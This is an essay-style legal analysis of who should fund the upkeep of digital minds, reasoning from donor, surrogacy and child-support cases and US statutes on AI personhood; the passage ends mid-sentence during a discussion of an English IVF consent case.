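# Who should pay for a digital copy's upkeep: lessons from donor, surrogacy and child-support law

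## Who might owe a digital copy its upkeep

A digital copy is a running duplicate of a mind, either an emulation of a person's brain or another instance of an AI system's software. Both kinds need computers and electricity for as long as they run, and no statute yet specifies who must pay for them. That gap is harmless for an ordinary program, but if a copy has interests that matter morally, a missed payment can end a life, or something close to one.

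Family law deals with a problem similar to deciding who should pay for a digital copy's upkeep. A child may have a genetic father who donated sperm to a clinic, a surrogate who carried the pregnancy and a couple who arranged it, and a court has to decide which of them pays for the child's support. Courts and legislatures have worked on this for decades. Almost nobody has written about the upkeep of copies, so applying family law's answers to them is mostly inference, and mistakes in that inference can be easy to miss.

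### How far each kind of copy exists

*The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched* defines a brain emulation as a computer model that tries to match a brain's parts and their interactions down to a chosen level of physical detail. Building one requires recordings of the brain's activity, a map of its wiring and digital modelling. Nobody has done this for a human being, and the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* describes that goal as "likely a few decades away". According to the University of Warwick's *How close are we to a digital twin human brain*, scientists can map every connection in a roundworm, which has 302 neurons, but a full map of a human brain, which has around 86 billion, is far beyond what anyone can build or afford.

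Work on fruit flies has gone further. Researchers published a wiring map of the 139,255 neurons in an adult female's brain in 2024, and one of an adult male's whole central nervous system in September 2026. In November a team presented a model that connects such wiring to a digital body with 96 leg muscles. According to the Chinese news report *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动* (许, 2026), some of the digital fly's artificial neurons fired in patterns like those of living flies when the team prompted it to walk left or right. 许 also cautions that complete maps exist for only a few species and show a nervous system's layout but not how it works.

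Hobbyists have posted videos of "fly brains" playing computer games. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) examined how the demonstrations work and concluded that "we have not uploaded flies". Most of the ones whose source he could find lacked a full loop from sensation to movement. In *The digital sphinx*, Tuthill and three colleagues (2026) connected a worm's wiring map to a model of a fly's body and trained an artificial network to translate between them. The hybrid walked like a real fly, but the team learned nothing about either animal from it. A court deciding whether a program was a copy of a particular woman would therefore need more than a good likeness.

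Companies routinely copy AI systems. A model consists largely of its weights, the numbers fixed by training, and a company that holds the weights can load them onto as many machines as it can pay for. Copying an AI agent that keeps memories takes slightly more work, because the memories must be copied too. It is not known whether such a system has any interests to protect. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) judges that no current system is a strong candidate for consciousness under any leading theory, and cites a survey in which 582 AI researchers gave a median chance of 25 to 30 per cent that AI will have some form of "inner experience" within a decade. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, expect a sufficiently faithful emulation of a human brain to be conscious, but find it "not obvious" whether present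 AI systems are. Such an emulation would therefore have a better claim to upkeep than a copy of a present AI system, but none exists yet.

### Ana and Ana-2

In an example with invented prices, a developer (here, the person or company that orders a copy) orders a copy of Ana, the original. The copy is called Ana-2. A host, the company whose computers run or store the copy, charges $2,000 a month to run Ana-2. This includes $20 for storage, which keeps her data intact, and $1,980 for computation. Together, storage and computation are her upkeep.

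While the host runs Ana-2, she thinks and has experiences, and the full charge is due. If the host pauses her, she experiences nothing, but her saved state stays on disk for $20 a month and the host can restart her where she left off. Deleting her ends the charges and destroys her saved state, permanently unless someone has a backup. How much is lost depends partly on when the host deletes her. A minute after copying, Ana still has nearly all of Ana-2's memories, but after five years, Ana-2 has five years of memories that exist nowhere else.

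A host could also run Ana-2 more slowly. Bostrom and Shulman hold that subjective time is proportional to the speed of computation, so a mind run at half speed experiences half as much in a month. If the cost of computation falls in proportion, Ana-2 at half speed costs $1,010. They also think that moving a mind from one computer to another can satisfy its interest in survival, and need not be objectionable if the mind consents. On that view, a host that no longer wants to run Ana-2 can transfer her data to another host instead of running her forever or deleting her.

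Parents have none of these options. Nobody can store a child at a hundredth of the cost until there is money to raise it, so family law has never had to separate a duty to preserve from a duty to provide a life. For digital copies the two duties can be separated, and different parties could owe them. Some companies already act on the duty to preserve, which is the cheaper of the two. Anthropic, for example, has promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models.

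Ana is one candidate to pay the $2,000, since she is the source of everything Ana-2 was on her first day. But she may have had no say in the copying, or may have agreed to a scan for some other purpose. Ana-2 also remembers earning Ana's savings, and might claim a share of them as her own money instead of asking for support. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that closely related AI instances may share rights and responsibilities, much as people are responsible for what they did when they were younger. They mention shared intellectual property and reputation, but do not extend the idea to living costs.

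The developer chose to create Ana-2 and presumably expected to gain by it. The host made no such choice, but it can switch Ana-2 off, and Ana-2 survives only if the host keeps running it. Often the developer and the host will be the same company, as when an AI firm copies its own model on its own machines. If nobody else pays, Ana-2's upkeep will go unfunded unless public money covers it.

The law could hold several parties liable for Ana-2's upkeep. Under joint and several liability, Ana-2 (or somebody acting for her) could collect the whole sum from any one of them, and whoever paid could then recover the money from whoever was at fault, a right called recourse. Strict liability would bind a party even without fault or consent, while a safe harbour would free a party that had followed set formalities. Because companies fail, a legislature could also require the developer to provide a financial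 guarantee beforehand, in the form of money, insurance or a bond. US bankruptcy law already favours child support and maintenance debts, which it calls domestic support obligations, over most other debts, but a host's unpaid invoices for Ana-2 would not have this priority.

### What Bostrom and Shulman propose

*Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* lists claims that its two authors put forward "very tentatively" and do not fully endorse. One, close to the question of upkeep, is that society in general, and an AI's creators in particular, have a moral obligation to consider the welfare of the AIs they create, provided those AIs meet the threshold for moral status. Creators here include both the AI's original developer and whoever causes a particular instance to exist.

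Bostrom and Shulman's "original developer" is the firm that first built the AI. The developer in Ana's case fits their other description, because it caused this instance to exist. If one company trains a model and a customer orders a copy, Bostrom and Shulman place an obligation on both. They give no separate role to the host, or to a human original unless she caused the copying herself. The obligation is to *consider* the copy's welfare. A developer could do that carefully and still not pay for Ana-2's upkeep, so a duty to pay needs a separate argument.

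In discussing why equal moral status need not mean equal treatment, Bostrom and Shulman observe that a parent has at least two reasons not to harm a child: the child's moral status, which gives everyone a reason, and the parental relationship, which binds this parent in particular. A duty of upkeep is of the second kind. Ana-2's moral status gives everyone a reason to wish her well, but it does not identify who should pay for her upkeep, as a special relationship would.

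Parents also tend to care for their children without a court order, but Bostrom and Shulman warn that normal parental instincts and sympathies may be missing when profit-oriented firms or states create digital minds. They conclude that regulation of AI reproduction must prevent the creation of minds that would not have adequately good lives. They add that digital minds may need some counterpart to child protection services, because a person could create, imprison or mistreat such a mind unseen inside a private computer. Child-support law can rely on most parents' affection and treat those who default as exceptions, but a law for copies would have to be effective against a company with no particular attachment to Ana-2.

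They also warn that because AI reproduction can be fast, cheap and industrial, a universal safety net would need limits on reproduction in the short run, not only in the very long run. At Ana's prices, if the developer doubled the number of Ana-2s ten times, which might take an afternoon, the resulting 1,024 copies would cost more than $2 million a month to run, or about $20,500 to store. A state that promised to run every abandoned copy would let developers determine the size of its bill, while promising only storage would cost a hundredth as much.

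*Comment on "Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society"* criticizes some of the propositions as "too conservative, too anthropomorphic", an attempt to fit the Universal Declaration of Human Rights to beings it was not written for. Shulman and Bostrom, who wrote the propositions, had themselves warned in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020) that many moral intuitions rest on assumptions about human nature that need not hold for digital minds. Borrowing from family law is even more open to this objection, since "child" may be the wrong category for something that its keeper can pause, slow down and multiply.

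### Why a copy could not sue for support

Companies own the weights and the machines, and people often call AI systems themselves property, but their legal category is unsettled. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) says US law does not recognise AI systems as legal persons with their own rights and duties, but has yet to settle whether they are products, services, platforms or something else. In any of these categories, a copy cannot bring a case, because standing to do so requires personhood, as Liebman (2026) notes in *Legislating Nonpersonhood*. The only jurisdiction Liebman found that had ever purported to treat a machine as a person was Saudi Arabia, which announced citizenship for a robot called Sophia in 2017, probably as a publicity stunt.

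Four US states have gone further and written the exclusion into statute.

- **Idaho** acted first. The governor signed the act on 31 March 2022, by the record at BillTrack50 (2022), and it took effect that July. Under Idaho Code's *Personhood Status* (2023), artificial intelligence "shall not be granted personhood", along with animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements". The provision sits in the chapter on parties to civil actions, which is exactly where a claim for support would run into it.
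- **North Dakota** followed in 2023. The North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *House Bill No. 1361* leaves artificial intelligence out of the definition of "person". Liebman stresses that legislators had dropped an outright ban from an earlier version, so the act only guides the reading of other statutes.
- **Utah** has the most thorough text, in force since May 2024. Utah Code's *Legal Personhood* (2024) forbids any governmental entity, courts included, to grant or recognise legal personhood in artificial intelligence.
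- **Tennessee** joined them in April 2026. According to FastDemocracy (2025), "person" in its code now excludes artificial intelligence, algorithms, software programs, computer hardware and any type of machine.

More such laws may come. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* counts bills in twelve states since 2022. Oklahoma's House passed one by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, and James (2026) reported in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* that a Kentucky legislator announced another in September. The Nonhuman Rights Project (2025), which litigates for animals, sued to overturn Utah's law, arguing that a legislature cannot dictate legal conclusions to judges. The case was still pending in June 2026.

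An emulated human fits these texts badly. Utah defines a human being as a member of the species *Homo sapiens*. Ana-2 has no body, so she probably does not qualify. But the chapter does not define "artificial intelligence", and her lawyer could argue that a copied human mind is not artificial in the relevant sense. That argument would achieve little in Tennessee, because Ana-2 is still a software program. No court has considered the point.

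These statutes stop a copy from holding a right to support, but a legislature could still place a duty on the developer and let a public official enforce it. Animal-cruelty law already works this way. An owner must feed a dog, and a prosecutor can act on the dog's behalf without treating it as a person. Such a duty would also suit the stated purpose of some of the bills. Oklahoma's sponsor wanted to keep companies from shifting "accidents onto the AI", and making a company pay for what it creates is a closely related idea. Ana could also sue on a contract if the developer had promised her to keep Ana-2 running.

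The statutes do narrow the list of possible debtors in one respect, since the original is a serious candidate only if it is human. Utah's definition of personhood covers obligations as well as rights, so if Ana were an AI system, she could not owe Ana-2 anything there.

### How family law takes parenthood apart

For most of its history, the law treated the parts of parenthood as inseparable. The woman who gave birth was the mother, her husband was presumed to be the father, and both had to support the child. Adoption separated the duty of support from biology by giving it in full to people who had neither conceived nor carried the child. Assisted reproduction then separated genetic parenthood from pregnancy.

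The law can now base parentage, the legal status of being someone's parent, on a genetic link, pregnancy or the intention to raise a child, depending on the circumstances. A gamete donor supplies sperm or eggs without meaning to be a parent. A gestational surrogate carries a child, conceived from another woman's egg, for others to raise. An intended parent arranges the birth in order to raise the child, and may have no biological connection to the child. Legal parents normally owe child support whether or not they help raise the child, so a father who never sees his child can still owe money every month.

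Lawmakers still give genetics a lot of weight. *Legal Personhood of Potential People* notes that Idaho and Utah deny personhood to AI but have statutes suggesting that embryos are people, which they justify on genetic grounds. It objects that genetics cannot explain why the same states treat corporations as persons.

Each part has a rough counterpart in Ana's case. The matching is an inference from the roles, and it is imperfect in every row.

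| Element | In a child's case | For Ana-2 | Where the match is weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic link | Genetic parents, including donors | Ana | Ana-2 starts with all of Ana's memories, not half of her genes |
| Pregnancy | The woman who gives birth | The host | Pregnancy ends after nine months; hosting has no natural end |
| Intention | Intended parents | The developer | The developer may want a worker or a product, not a child to raise |
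| Support | Usually the legal parents | Nobody yet | A copy can wait in storage; a child cannot |

### When an analogy is sound

A lawyer for any of the three candidates could easily find a resemblance like these that helps. A family-law case is a useful guide to copies only if the duty in that case is based on a fact that also holds for copies.

We can look for the fact that creates a duty to pay by comparing cases that differ as little as possible. Suppose two men are each the genetic father of a child. One donated sperm through a clinic and complied with the donation statute, while the other conceived the child with a partner. If only the second has to pay, a genetic link isn't enough to create the duty, which must depend on something about how the child came to exist. It would then be a mistake to charge Ana merely because Ana-2 has her mind. It would be better to ask what Ana did, such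 as whether she ordered the copy or only lay in a scanner for a medical study.

The second part can fail for the host, even though the host keeps Ana-2 running from moment to moment much as a surrogate sustains a pregnancy. If surrogates owe no support because other people bound themselves, before the pregnancy began, to raise the child, their exemption does not extend to a host that took in Ana-2 without a solvent developer to support her.

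Some of the facts that ground a duty of support concern the child rather than the parents. Young children cannot earn a living, but Ana-2 has Ana's skills from the start and might support herself, as copied minds do in the economy that the economist Robin Hanson imagines. Children also do not agree to be born, whereas Ana-2 may well remember signing the consent form. It is uncertain whether that memory binds her, even when Ana is human. It is less certain still when the original is an AI system because, as Bostrom and Shulman warn, whoever designs a mind may also have engineered its consent.

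## Sperm donors who were sued for support

In 2009 William Marotta, a mechanic in Topeka, Kansas, gave sperm to two women who wanted a child together. The state then spent four years trying to make him pay for the child. Although he didn't go through a clinic, he otherwise did nearly everything a clinic donor does, so his case is useful for identifying the fact that creates a duty to pay.

### The case against William Marotta

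Angela Bauer and Jennifer Schreiner advertised for a donor on Craigslist in March 2009. In an email to Marotta they described themselves as a "financially stable lesbian couple", according to the Associated Press' *State pursuing child support from sperm donor* (2012). They gave him a contract that he believed they had downloaded from the internet. He took it home, did not consult a lawyer, and signed it with them on 30 March. The contract said he would have no paternal rights, and that the women would hold him harmless if anyone, including a state agency, demanded child support from him.

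On three consecutive nights in April he brought semen to their home in a specimen cup, and the women did the insemination themselves. Schreiner gave birth to a girl in December, and the couple separated a year later. According to the District Court of Shawnee County's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2014), Schreiner applied for state benefits for the girl in February 2011 and again in July 2012. She identified the father only as a "donor" the first time and an "anonymous sperm donor" the second, and did not mention Bauer either time. The Kansas Department for Children and Families cut off her benefits until she produced a copy of the contract, which had Marotta's name on it. On 3 October 2012 the department asked the court to declare him the father.

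Neither woman wanted this. The department could sue anyway because parents who apply for welfare must assign the state their right to collect support, as Verdict's *Why a Craigslist Sperm Donor Owes Child Support* explains. In KMUW's *State Trying To Make Sperm Donor Pay Child Support* (2013), a spokeswoman said the department would have left Marotta alone if it had not already paid for the child's health care.

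Judge Mary Mattivi ruled for the state on 22 January 2014. Under the Kansas statute, a "donor of semen provided to a licensed physician" for inseminating a woman other than his wife "is treated in law as if he were not the birth father", unless he and the woman agree otherwise in writing. Nobody had given Marotta's semen to a physician, so the statute did not protect him, and Mattivi found him the "presumptive father". He had sworn that he had no reason to doubt that a medical professional would do the insemination, but Mattivi considered ignorance of the law no excuse.

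The Kansas Supreme Court then required a hearing on whether a genetic test would be in the girl's interest. After the hearing, Mattivi ordered the test. The Associated Press reported in 2015 that she called Marotta "not a mere donor of sperm" because he had written to the couple during the pregnancy, visited Schreiner in hospital and held the baby. *Presumption of paternity*, a statute published by the Kansas Office of Revisor of Statutes, makes a man the presumed father if a genetic test shows a probability of 97 per cent or more that he is the father.

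Bauer had a presumption in her favour too. The same statute presumes parentage when a man "notoriously or in writing recognizes paternity", and Kansas applies it to women as well. When two presumptions conflict, the judge must follow the one with the "weightier considerations of policy and logic", including the child's best interests. On 22 November 2016 Mattivi held that Bauer's presumption was "superior", partly because Marotta had had so little contact with the girl, as Hanna reported in *Judge Rules Sperm Donor Not On Hook For Child Support*. Bauer became the second parent and Marotta owed nothing. In *In re W.L* (2020), the Kansas Supreme Court confirmed that a birth mother's female partner can become a legal parent this way, provided the mother had consented to shared parenting when the child was born.

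News reports put the state's claim at $6,000, $4,000 or $1,600, and each figure was right at some point because the claim shrank over time. In 2012 the department sought to recover $189 in cash aid and nearly $6,000 in medical costs. By February 2014 it had reduced the total to $4,000, according to WBUR's *Court To Sperm Donor* (2014). Susan Donaldson James (2014), in *Kansas Sperm Donor Ordered to Pay Child Support*, reported that the court had ordered Marotta to repay that $4,000, but the order doesn't specify an amount. By 2016 the state was asking for $1,625.92 plus ongoing support, which could have continued until the girl turned 18.

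Reports also differ on whether Marotta took the $50 per donation that the contract offered. The BBC's *Kansas sperm donor to same-sex couple not liable for child support* says he did. His lawyer said in 2012 that he had turned it down, and Alcock's *Sperm donor won't have to pay child support* also says he donated for free. The statute does not mention payment, so whether he was paid would not have changed the result.

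### Why the waiver failed

All three people who signed the contract asked the court to respect it. Mattivi refused because Kansas ends parental rights only through adoption, a ruling that the child needs the state's care, or a finding that the parent is unfit. She added that a child is entitled to support from its parents, who cannot abandon the obligation.

The Kansas Supreme Court explained in *In re Marriage of Schoby* (2000) that parents cannot bargain away child support because it belongs to the child. David and Donna Schoby had agreed in their divorce settlement, with a court's approval, that support for each child would stop if the child married. Their son Michael married at 16, and David asked to stop paying for him. Donna was still buying Michael's food and helping with his rent, and he moved back in with her when he and his wife separated. The court refused to treat the marriage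 as an automatic end to support. It called support "a right of the child" and said only a court order could reduce or end it.

*Schoby* also repeats an older Kansas holding, from *Grimes v. Grimes* (1956), that a father cannot escape his duty by contracting with someone else to assume it. If that principle applied to copies, a developer that owed Ana-2 her upkeep could hire a subsidiary to pay the host, but would still be liable if the subsidiary stopped paying.

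The women's promise to hold Marotta harmless, by contrast, left the girl's right to support from him intact. At most, it gave him a claim against the women for whatever he had to pay, and that claim would have been worth little because Schreiner was on benefits and Bauer could not work. A developer's promise to indemnify Ana would be just as weak if the developer went bankrupt.

Verdict's article contrasts Marotta's case with *Frazier v. Goudschaal* (2013), in which the Kansas Supreme Court enforced a co-parenting agreement between two women. The article suggests that Kansas parents can create parental rights by contract but cannot cancel them. Under a similar rule for copies, a court would hold a developer to a written promise to support Ana-2, but would not enforce a clause in which everyone disclaimed responsibility for her.

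*Schoby* fits Ana-2 less well in one respect. Marotta's daughter signed nothing, whereas Ana-2 remembers signing whatever Ana signed before the scan, so a developer could argue that she waived her own right to upkeep. But the person who signed knew that one of her successors would go home with her savings, and may have expected to be that one, so waiving the copy's support would have seemed a small concession. I expect a court would be wary of enforcing the waiver against the successor who woke up on a server.

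### How other donor laws treat an insemination at home

The physician rule comes from the Uniform Parentage Act of 1973, a model law that each state could adopt or ignore. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Sperm donor fights Kansas request to pay child support*, a spokeswoman for the Kansas department defended the rule by saying that without a physician or clinic, there is still a question about who the father is. That is a reasonable concern, but nobody in Marotta's case doubted who the donor was.

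The model law's drafters recommended dropping the physician requirement in 2000 and again in 2002, and eleven states had done so by 2016, according to Hanna. The Uniform Law Commission's *Uniform Parentage Act (2017)* also omits the requirement.

| Law | Rule for donors | Does it protect a donor when the insemination is at home? |
|---|---|---|
| Kansas | Not the father if the semen goes to a licensed physician | No |
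| Uniform Parentage Act (2017), section 702 | Not a parent of a child conceived by assisted reproduction | Yes |
| United Kingdom, section 41 of the 2008 act | Not the father if he donated for the treatment of others under the licensing system | No |

The 2017 act is not itself law, but states have enacted its wording. Under the Vermont Legislature's *Parental status of donor*, a donor "is not a parent", with exceptions for spouses and for donors who agree in writing to be parents, and the statute does not require a clinic. The Michigan Legislature lists vaginal insemination among the methods of assisted reproduction, so insemination at home with a syringe counts.

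Britain relies on licensed clinics instead. Under the *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 2008*, an unmarried man becomes the agreed father of a donor-conceived child if he and the woman each give notice of consent to the person responsible at the clinic. The donor is then not the legal father, and the clinic's files show who is. New York requires neither a physician nor a clinic. A donor there is not a parent if there is "proof of donative intent", in the words of Divorce.law's *N.Y. Fam. Ct. Act § 581-302* (2026).

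In all of these systems, a donor who avoids a parent's duties also loses a parent's rights. According to the drafters' comment on an earlier version of section 702, reproduced in the Maine Legislature's *Parental status of donor*, a donor can neither sue for parental rights nor "be sued and required to support the resulting child". In the Kansas Courts' *In re K.M.H* (2007), a donor wanted to be a father to twins and said their mother had agreed. Because a physician had done the insemination and there was no written agreement, the clause that later failed to protect Marotta denied this donor parental rights.

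### Brito v. Salas

In *Brito v. Salas*, decided on 30 December 2025, the Supreme Court of Florida considered whether a sperm donor had lost his parental rights. Angel Rivera had brought sperm to the home of Ashley Brito and Jennifer Salas, and Brito became pregnant using a home insemination kit. The women then married, and the birth certificate named both of them. They separated a little over a year after the birth, and Brito took the child with her. Rivera asked a court to recognise him as the legal father, and Brito sided with him against Salas.

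Under a 1993 Florida statute, "the donor" of eggs, sperm or embryos gives up all parental rights and obligations. It exempts "the commissioning couple" and a father who has signed a preplanned adoption agreement. Two lower courts held that Rivera was plainly a donor and fit neither exception. The Florida Supreme Court reversed by four votes to three, in an opinion by Justice Grosshans.

Much of the opinion depends on the word "the". The legislature wrote "the donor" and "the commissioning couple", so Grosshans reasoned that it meant a particular situation involving both. A neighbouring section defines a commissioning couple as the intended parents of a child conceived by assisted reproductive technology, which it defines as procedures involving "laboratory handling of human eggs or preembryos". A home kit involves no laboratory, so there was no commissioning couple and the statute did not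 apply. Grosshans added that the lower courts' reading could take away a husband's rights if he and his wife used a home kit and failed to consent in writing.

Justice Couriel, joined by Justices Francis and Sasso, thought a donor was anyone who gives, so Rivera became one when he left a sample with a couple he knew to be prospective parents. In Couriel's view, the word "the" didn't matter, because nobody disputed who the donor was. He also found it odd to limit a whole rule by a definition that enters it only through an exception, and he objected that the decision allowed a child a third parent when Florida law provides for two.

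I find the point about the exception hard to rebut. The majority's test is also awkward because a doctor can inseminate a patient in a clinic without handling eggs in a laboratory, so some donors who did use a doctor may have lost the statute's protection along with Rivera.

The court did not decide whether Rivera is the child's father or whether a child can have three legal parents. Rivera still has to qualify under Florida's ordinary paternity law, and the child was born to a married couple. In earlier cases, a biological father could displace a mother's husband only with clear and convincing evidence that this would serve the child's best interests. In a footnote, the court wrote that its opinion gives no rights or obligations to people who have waived them or been relieved of them "by contract or otherwise", but it didn't specify which contracts would have that effect.

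Nobody was asking Rivera for child support. But the statute covers obligations as well as rights, so under the same holding, a Florida donor who supplies sperm for a home kit loses the statute's protection from those obligations, even if he never wants to see the child.

### A safe harbour for originals

These laws are hard to extend to Ana, first because a safe harbour only protects people who would otherwise be liable. By not using a physician, Marotta lost that protection and became subject to Kansas's ordinary presumptions of paternity, including the genetic one. No law presumes that an original is her copy's parent, so Ana currently has no liability to be excused from. If a legislature exempted originals who followed certain steps, a court could infer that all the others must pay, creating the duty that the exemption was meant to limit. The statute would first need to state whether originals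 owe support by default.

Suppose it did, and made originals liable unless they used the safe harbour. Several formalities could do the work of the Kansas physician or the British clinic:

- Before the scan, Ana signs a statement of what it is for and whether anyone may run it as a mind. This corresponds to New York's proof of donative intent.
- A licensed body, such as a scanning clinic or an escrow agent, receives the scan and keeps the records.
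- The developer gives that body a signed notice accepting responsibility for upkeep, much as a British father gives notice to a clinic.
- The developer shows that it can pay. None of the donor rules described here requires this.
- The licensed body registers every copy made from the scan, because one scan can produce a thousand Ana-2s as easily as one.

Ana controls only the first of these steps and, if she chooses where to have the scan, the second. Marotta's lawyer, Hannah Schroller, objected to the Kansas rule on similar grounds. She argued that under the state's reading, a woman could have sperm shipped to her house, inseminate herself without a doctor and then pursue the donor for support. His liability would depend on what she did after he donated. A law for copies could avoid this by settling Ana's liability when she hands over the scan. If the developer later skipped its notice or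 started unregistered copies, the developer, not Ana, would be liable for them.

AI originals need a different arrangement because the company that holds an AI system's weights hands them over, not the system itself. If the company publishes the weights for anyone to download, no intermediary keeps records and no one can know who will run copies. A rule like Kansas's would expose the company to claims for every copy, while one like Vermont's would free it completely. If such systems turn out to have interests that matter morally, the choice between those rules could determine whether companies can afford to publish weights.

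A safe harbour that treated Ana like a donor would also take away any say she has over whether the host pauses Ana-2, slows her down or deletes her. Many sperm donors would not mind being strangers to the child, but Ana might mind a great deal being a stranger to someone who remembers her childhood. A written opt-in like those in Kansas and Vermont could let Ana agree to share responsibility for Ana-2 and keep a say in return.

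Informal contact can count against a sperm donor in a support case. In her 2015 order, Mattivi counted Marotta's hospital visit and emails against him, and in 2016 his lack of contact with the girl helped him. If a court treated Ana's visits to Ana-2 as evidence that she was more than a donor, a lawyer would tell her to stay away.

### Half a genome and a whole mind

Ana supplies all of Ana-2's memories, skills and attachments, whereas a sperm donor supplies half of a child's genes, and another man's sperm might have suited the couple just as well. If people are responsible in proportion to what they contribute, Ana seems far more responsible for Ana-2 than Marotta was for the girl.

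But donor status doesn't depend on how much of the genome someone contributes. Marotta, a clinic donor and a husband each contribute half of a child's genome, and Kansas treats the three differently. The Florida and Vermont statutes also cover donated embryos, so a couple who give away an embryo made from their own egg and sperm can count as donors even though together they supplied its entire genome.

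The objection is stronger if it concerns what Ana gives. Ana-2 will wake up knowing Ana's secrets and expecting to go home to a family that already has Ana. Ana can foresee better than anyone which parts of this Ana-2 would find unbearable. That is a good reason to set a higher standard for Ana's consent than for a sperm donor's, perhaps by requiring independent advice and a waiting period. I don't think it is a good reason to charge her $2,000 a month if she was scanned for a medical study and never asked for a copy. If she ordered the copy herself, her intention would be a separate reason to make her pay. Charging someone who was copied without her knowledge would make her liable without her consent, a problem no donor form can solve.

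### When nobody else can pay

Marotta may have avoided paying child support only because Bauer could be held responsible instead. Ellen Trachman, a lawyer writing for Above the Law, thought that if Schreiner had been single, Marotta "likely would have been on the hook for 18 years". On this view, donors avoid support when someone else can pay, and Ana would be safe from a claim for the copy's upkeep only as long as the developer was solvent.

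Marotta avoided paying support because another person, Bauer, had a better claim to be the parent, whether or not she had any money. Bauer was living on disability benefits, and Trachman notes that her inability to support the child was the one factor against her. Mattivi chose her anyway, and Kansas taxpayers never recovered their $1,625.92.

The Kansas donor needed someone else to be recognised as the second parent only because he had not given his semen to a physician. The Kansas clause protects donors who do so, even if the child has no second parent. In Britain, the official notes to the *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 2008* say that a man who donates for the treatment of others is not the father even if the child has no other legal father. He therefore owes no child support when the mother is single, however poor she is.

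A single woman's child still has a mother to provide support, though, while Ana-2 might have nobody. If the law frees Ana and the developer then fails, the host is left with an unpaid bill and the power to switch Ana-2 off. The formalities for copies should therefore include proof of funds, even though these donor laws don't require it. The licensed body would check the developer's funds before releasing the scan. If the developer ran out of money five years later, Ana would still not have to pay, and the shortfall would be covered by whatever guarantee the law had required or by the public.

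## Parents who never consented

If a developer ran Ana-2 from a stolen scan, or from one that Ana gave a hospital for a medical study, Ana would have no donor form to protect her. Courts in several countries have heard cases about people who became parents because someone else wronged them, and most of those people still had to pay for raising the child.

### Hermesmann v. Seyer

Shane Seyer became a father after his babysitter committed a crime against him. He was 13 when the child was conceived and she was 17. Kansas law did not allow anyone under 16 to consent to sex. In *State ex rel. Hermesmann v. Seyer* (1993), the Supreme Court of Kansas accepted that the admitted facts proved the crime, although the babysitter had pleaded to a lesser charge in juvenile court. She received welfare payments for the baby and assigned her right to child support to the state, as Jennifer Schreiner did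 two decades later in William Marotta's case. The state welfare agency then asked for a ruling that Seyer was the father and had to repay the agency.

A hearing officer decided that Seyer owed support only from the date of the hearing, in December 1991. The district judge went further, ordering him to pay $50 a month and making him and the mother jointly and severally liable for the full $7,068 that the state had spent on the birth and on benefits up to February 1992.

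On appeal, Seyer argued that because he could not consent, he was not responsible for the birth and so could not owe support. The court rejected this argument, holding that the rule about consent helped settle guilt in criminal cases but had no bearing on a civil case about child support. Courts in Wisconsin and Colorado had already reasoned this way. Seyer did not dispute that he was the biological father, and the Kansas parentage statute made no exception for minors. It required judges to appoint a guardian for a father who was a minor, so the legislature had clearly considered such fathers.

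Seyer also argued that the state's policy of protecting juveniles should outweigh its policy of making parents pay. The court agreed that the two policies conflicted, but it put the interests of the child, "the only truly innocent party", above those of both parents. Seyer also asked the court to make the mother pay alone. The court replied that a statute required joint and several liability when more than one person owed support, and that nothing in Kansas law let a mother's wrongdoing reduce what a father owed. It did not consider whether Seyer could later recover his payments from the mother.

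The agency's lawyer then admitted that it had never intended to collect the $7,068. The judges wrote that its reason for seeking the money "still eludes us".

The phrase about innocence is the weakest part of the opinion, because the court had just accepted that Seyer was the victim of a crime. The court also described its task as weighing the child's support against the protection of juveniles from "improvident acts", which assumes that he acted improvidently. Nobody asked the court to decide whether he had acted voluntarily in the ordinary sense, so it did not rule on a parent who took no part in the conception. If a developer copied Ana from a stolen scan, she would have taken no part in making the copy.

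### A husband who refused

In April 1992, Eric Wildhagen told his wife and a nurse at an Illinois clinic that he did not consent to artificial insemination. According to his wife, he added that she could go ahead alone. She had seven inseminations with donor sperm without telling him. She became pregnant with a son in about October 1993 and filed for divorce three months later, asking Wildhagen to support the child. She said she had relied on her doctor's written assurance that her husband would be legally responsible.

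The Appellate Court of Illinois held in *In re Marriage of Witbeck-Wildhagen* (1996) that Wildhagen owed no support for the boy his wife had conceived by artificial insemination. An Illinois statute treated a husband as the father if he consented to the insemination in writing, and Wildhagen had not consented in any form. The judges recognised the boy's right to support but held that they could not make someone who was not his parent pay for it. They also concluded that a husband must consent in writing before each procedure. By that standard, Ana's signed consent to one copy would not cover a second.

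A husband who behaves as if he consented may still have to pay support. Before 2003, an Illinois appellate court ordered support from a man who had signed nothing but had shown his consent by his conduct before, during and after the pregnancy. The Illinois Supreme Court reversed that decision on other grounds. In 2003, according to the Illinois State Bar Association's *Subject Index Child Support*, the supreme court held that the lack of written consent barred a paternity claim against a mother's boyfriend but not common-law claims for support.

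Seyer was the genetic father and Wildhagen was not, so their cases do not show whether a genetic link is enough to make someone pay for a child if they did nothing to cause the birth. Men whose sperm or embryos a clinic used without their consent are a closer match for Ana.

### The forged consent form

The man known in court as ARB had a son in 2008 after he and his partner, R, had IVF treatment at a London clinic. The clinic froze their remaining embryos and agreed not to thaw any without written consent from both of them. The couple separated in July 2010. That October R forged ARB's signature on the consent form, and in November the clinic implanted an embryo. R gave birth to a daughter in 2011. ARB accepted his share of responsibility for the girl but sued the clinic for what it would cost him to raise her.

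In *ARB v IVF Hammersmith* (2018), the Court of Appeal held that the clinic had broken a strict duty to obtain signed consent. The clinic had argued that it promised only to take reasonable care, as professionals usually do. The judges replied that thawing an embryo requires skill and can go wrong despite every care, whereas getting a document signed requires no medical skill. They thought a strict duty was more appropriate because forgery was a known risk in fertility treatment.

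The court also criticised the clinic's procedure. Staff witnessed the signatures if both partners attended, but if only one came, they gave that partner the form to bring back signed by the other. The court said that leaving signatures unwitnessed when forgery was most likely "makes a mockery" of the process.

ARB still recovered nothing for his daughter's upbringing. In two earlier cases, *McFarlane* and *Rees*, the House of Lords had refused these costs to parents who conceived after medical negligence. The Court of Appeal extended that policy to ARB's contract, for these reasons:

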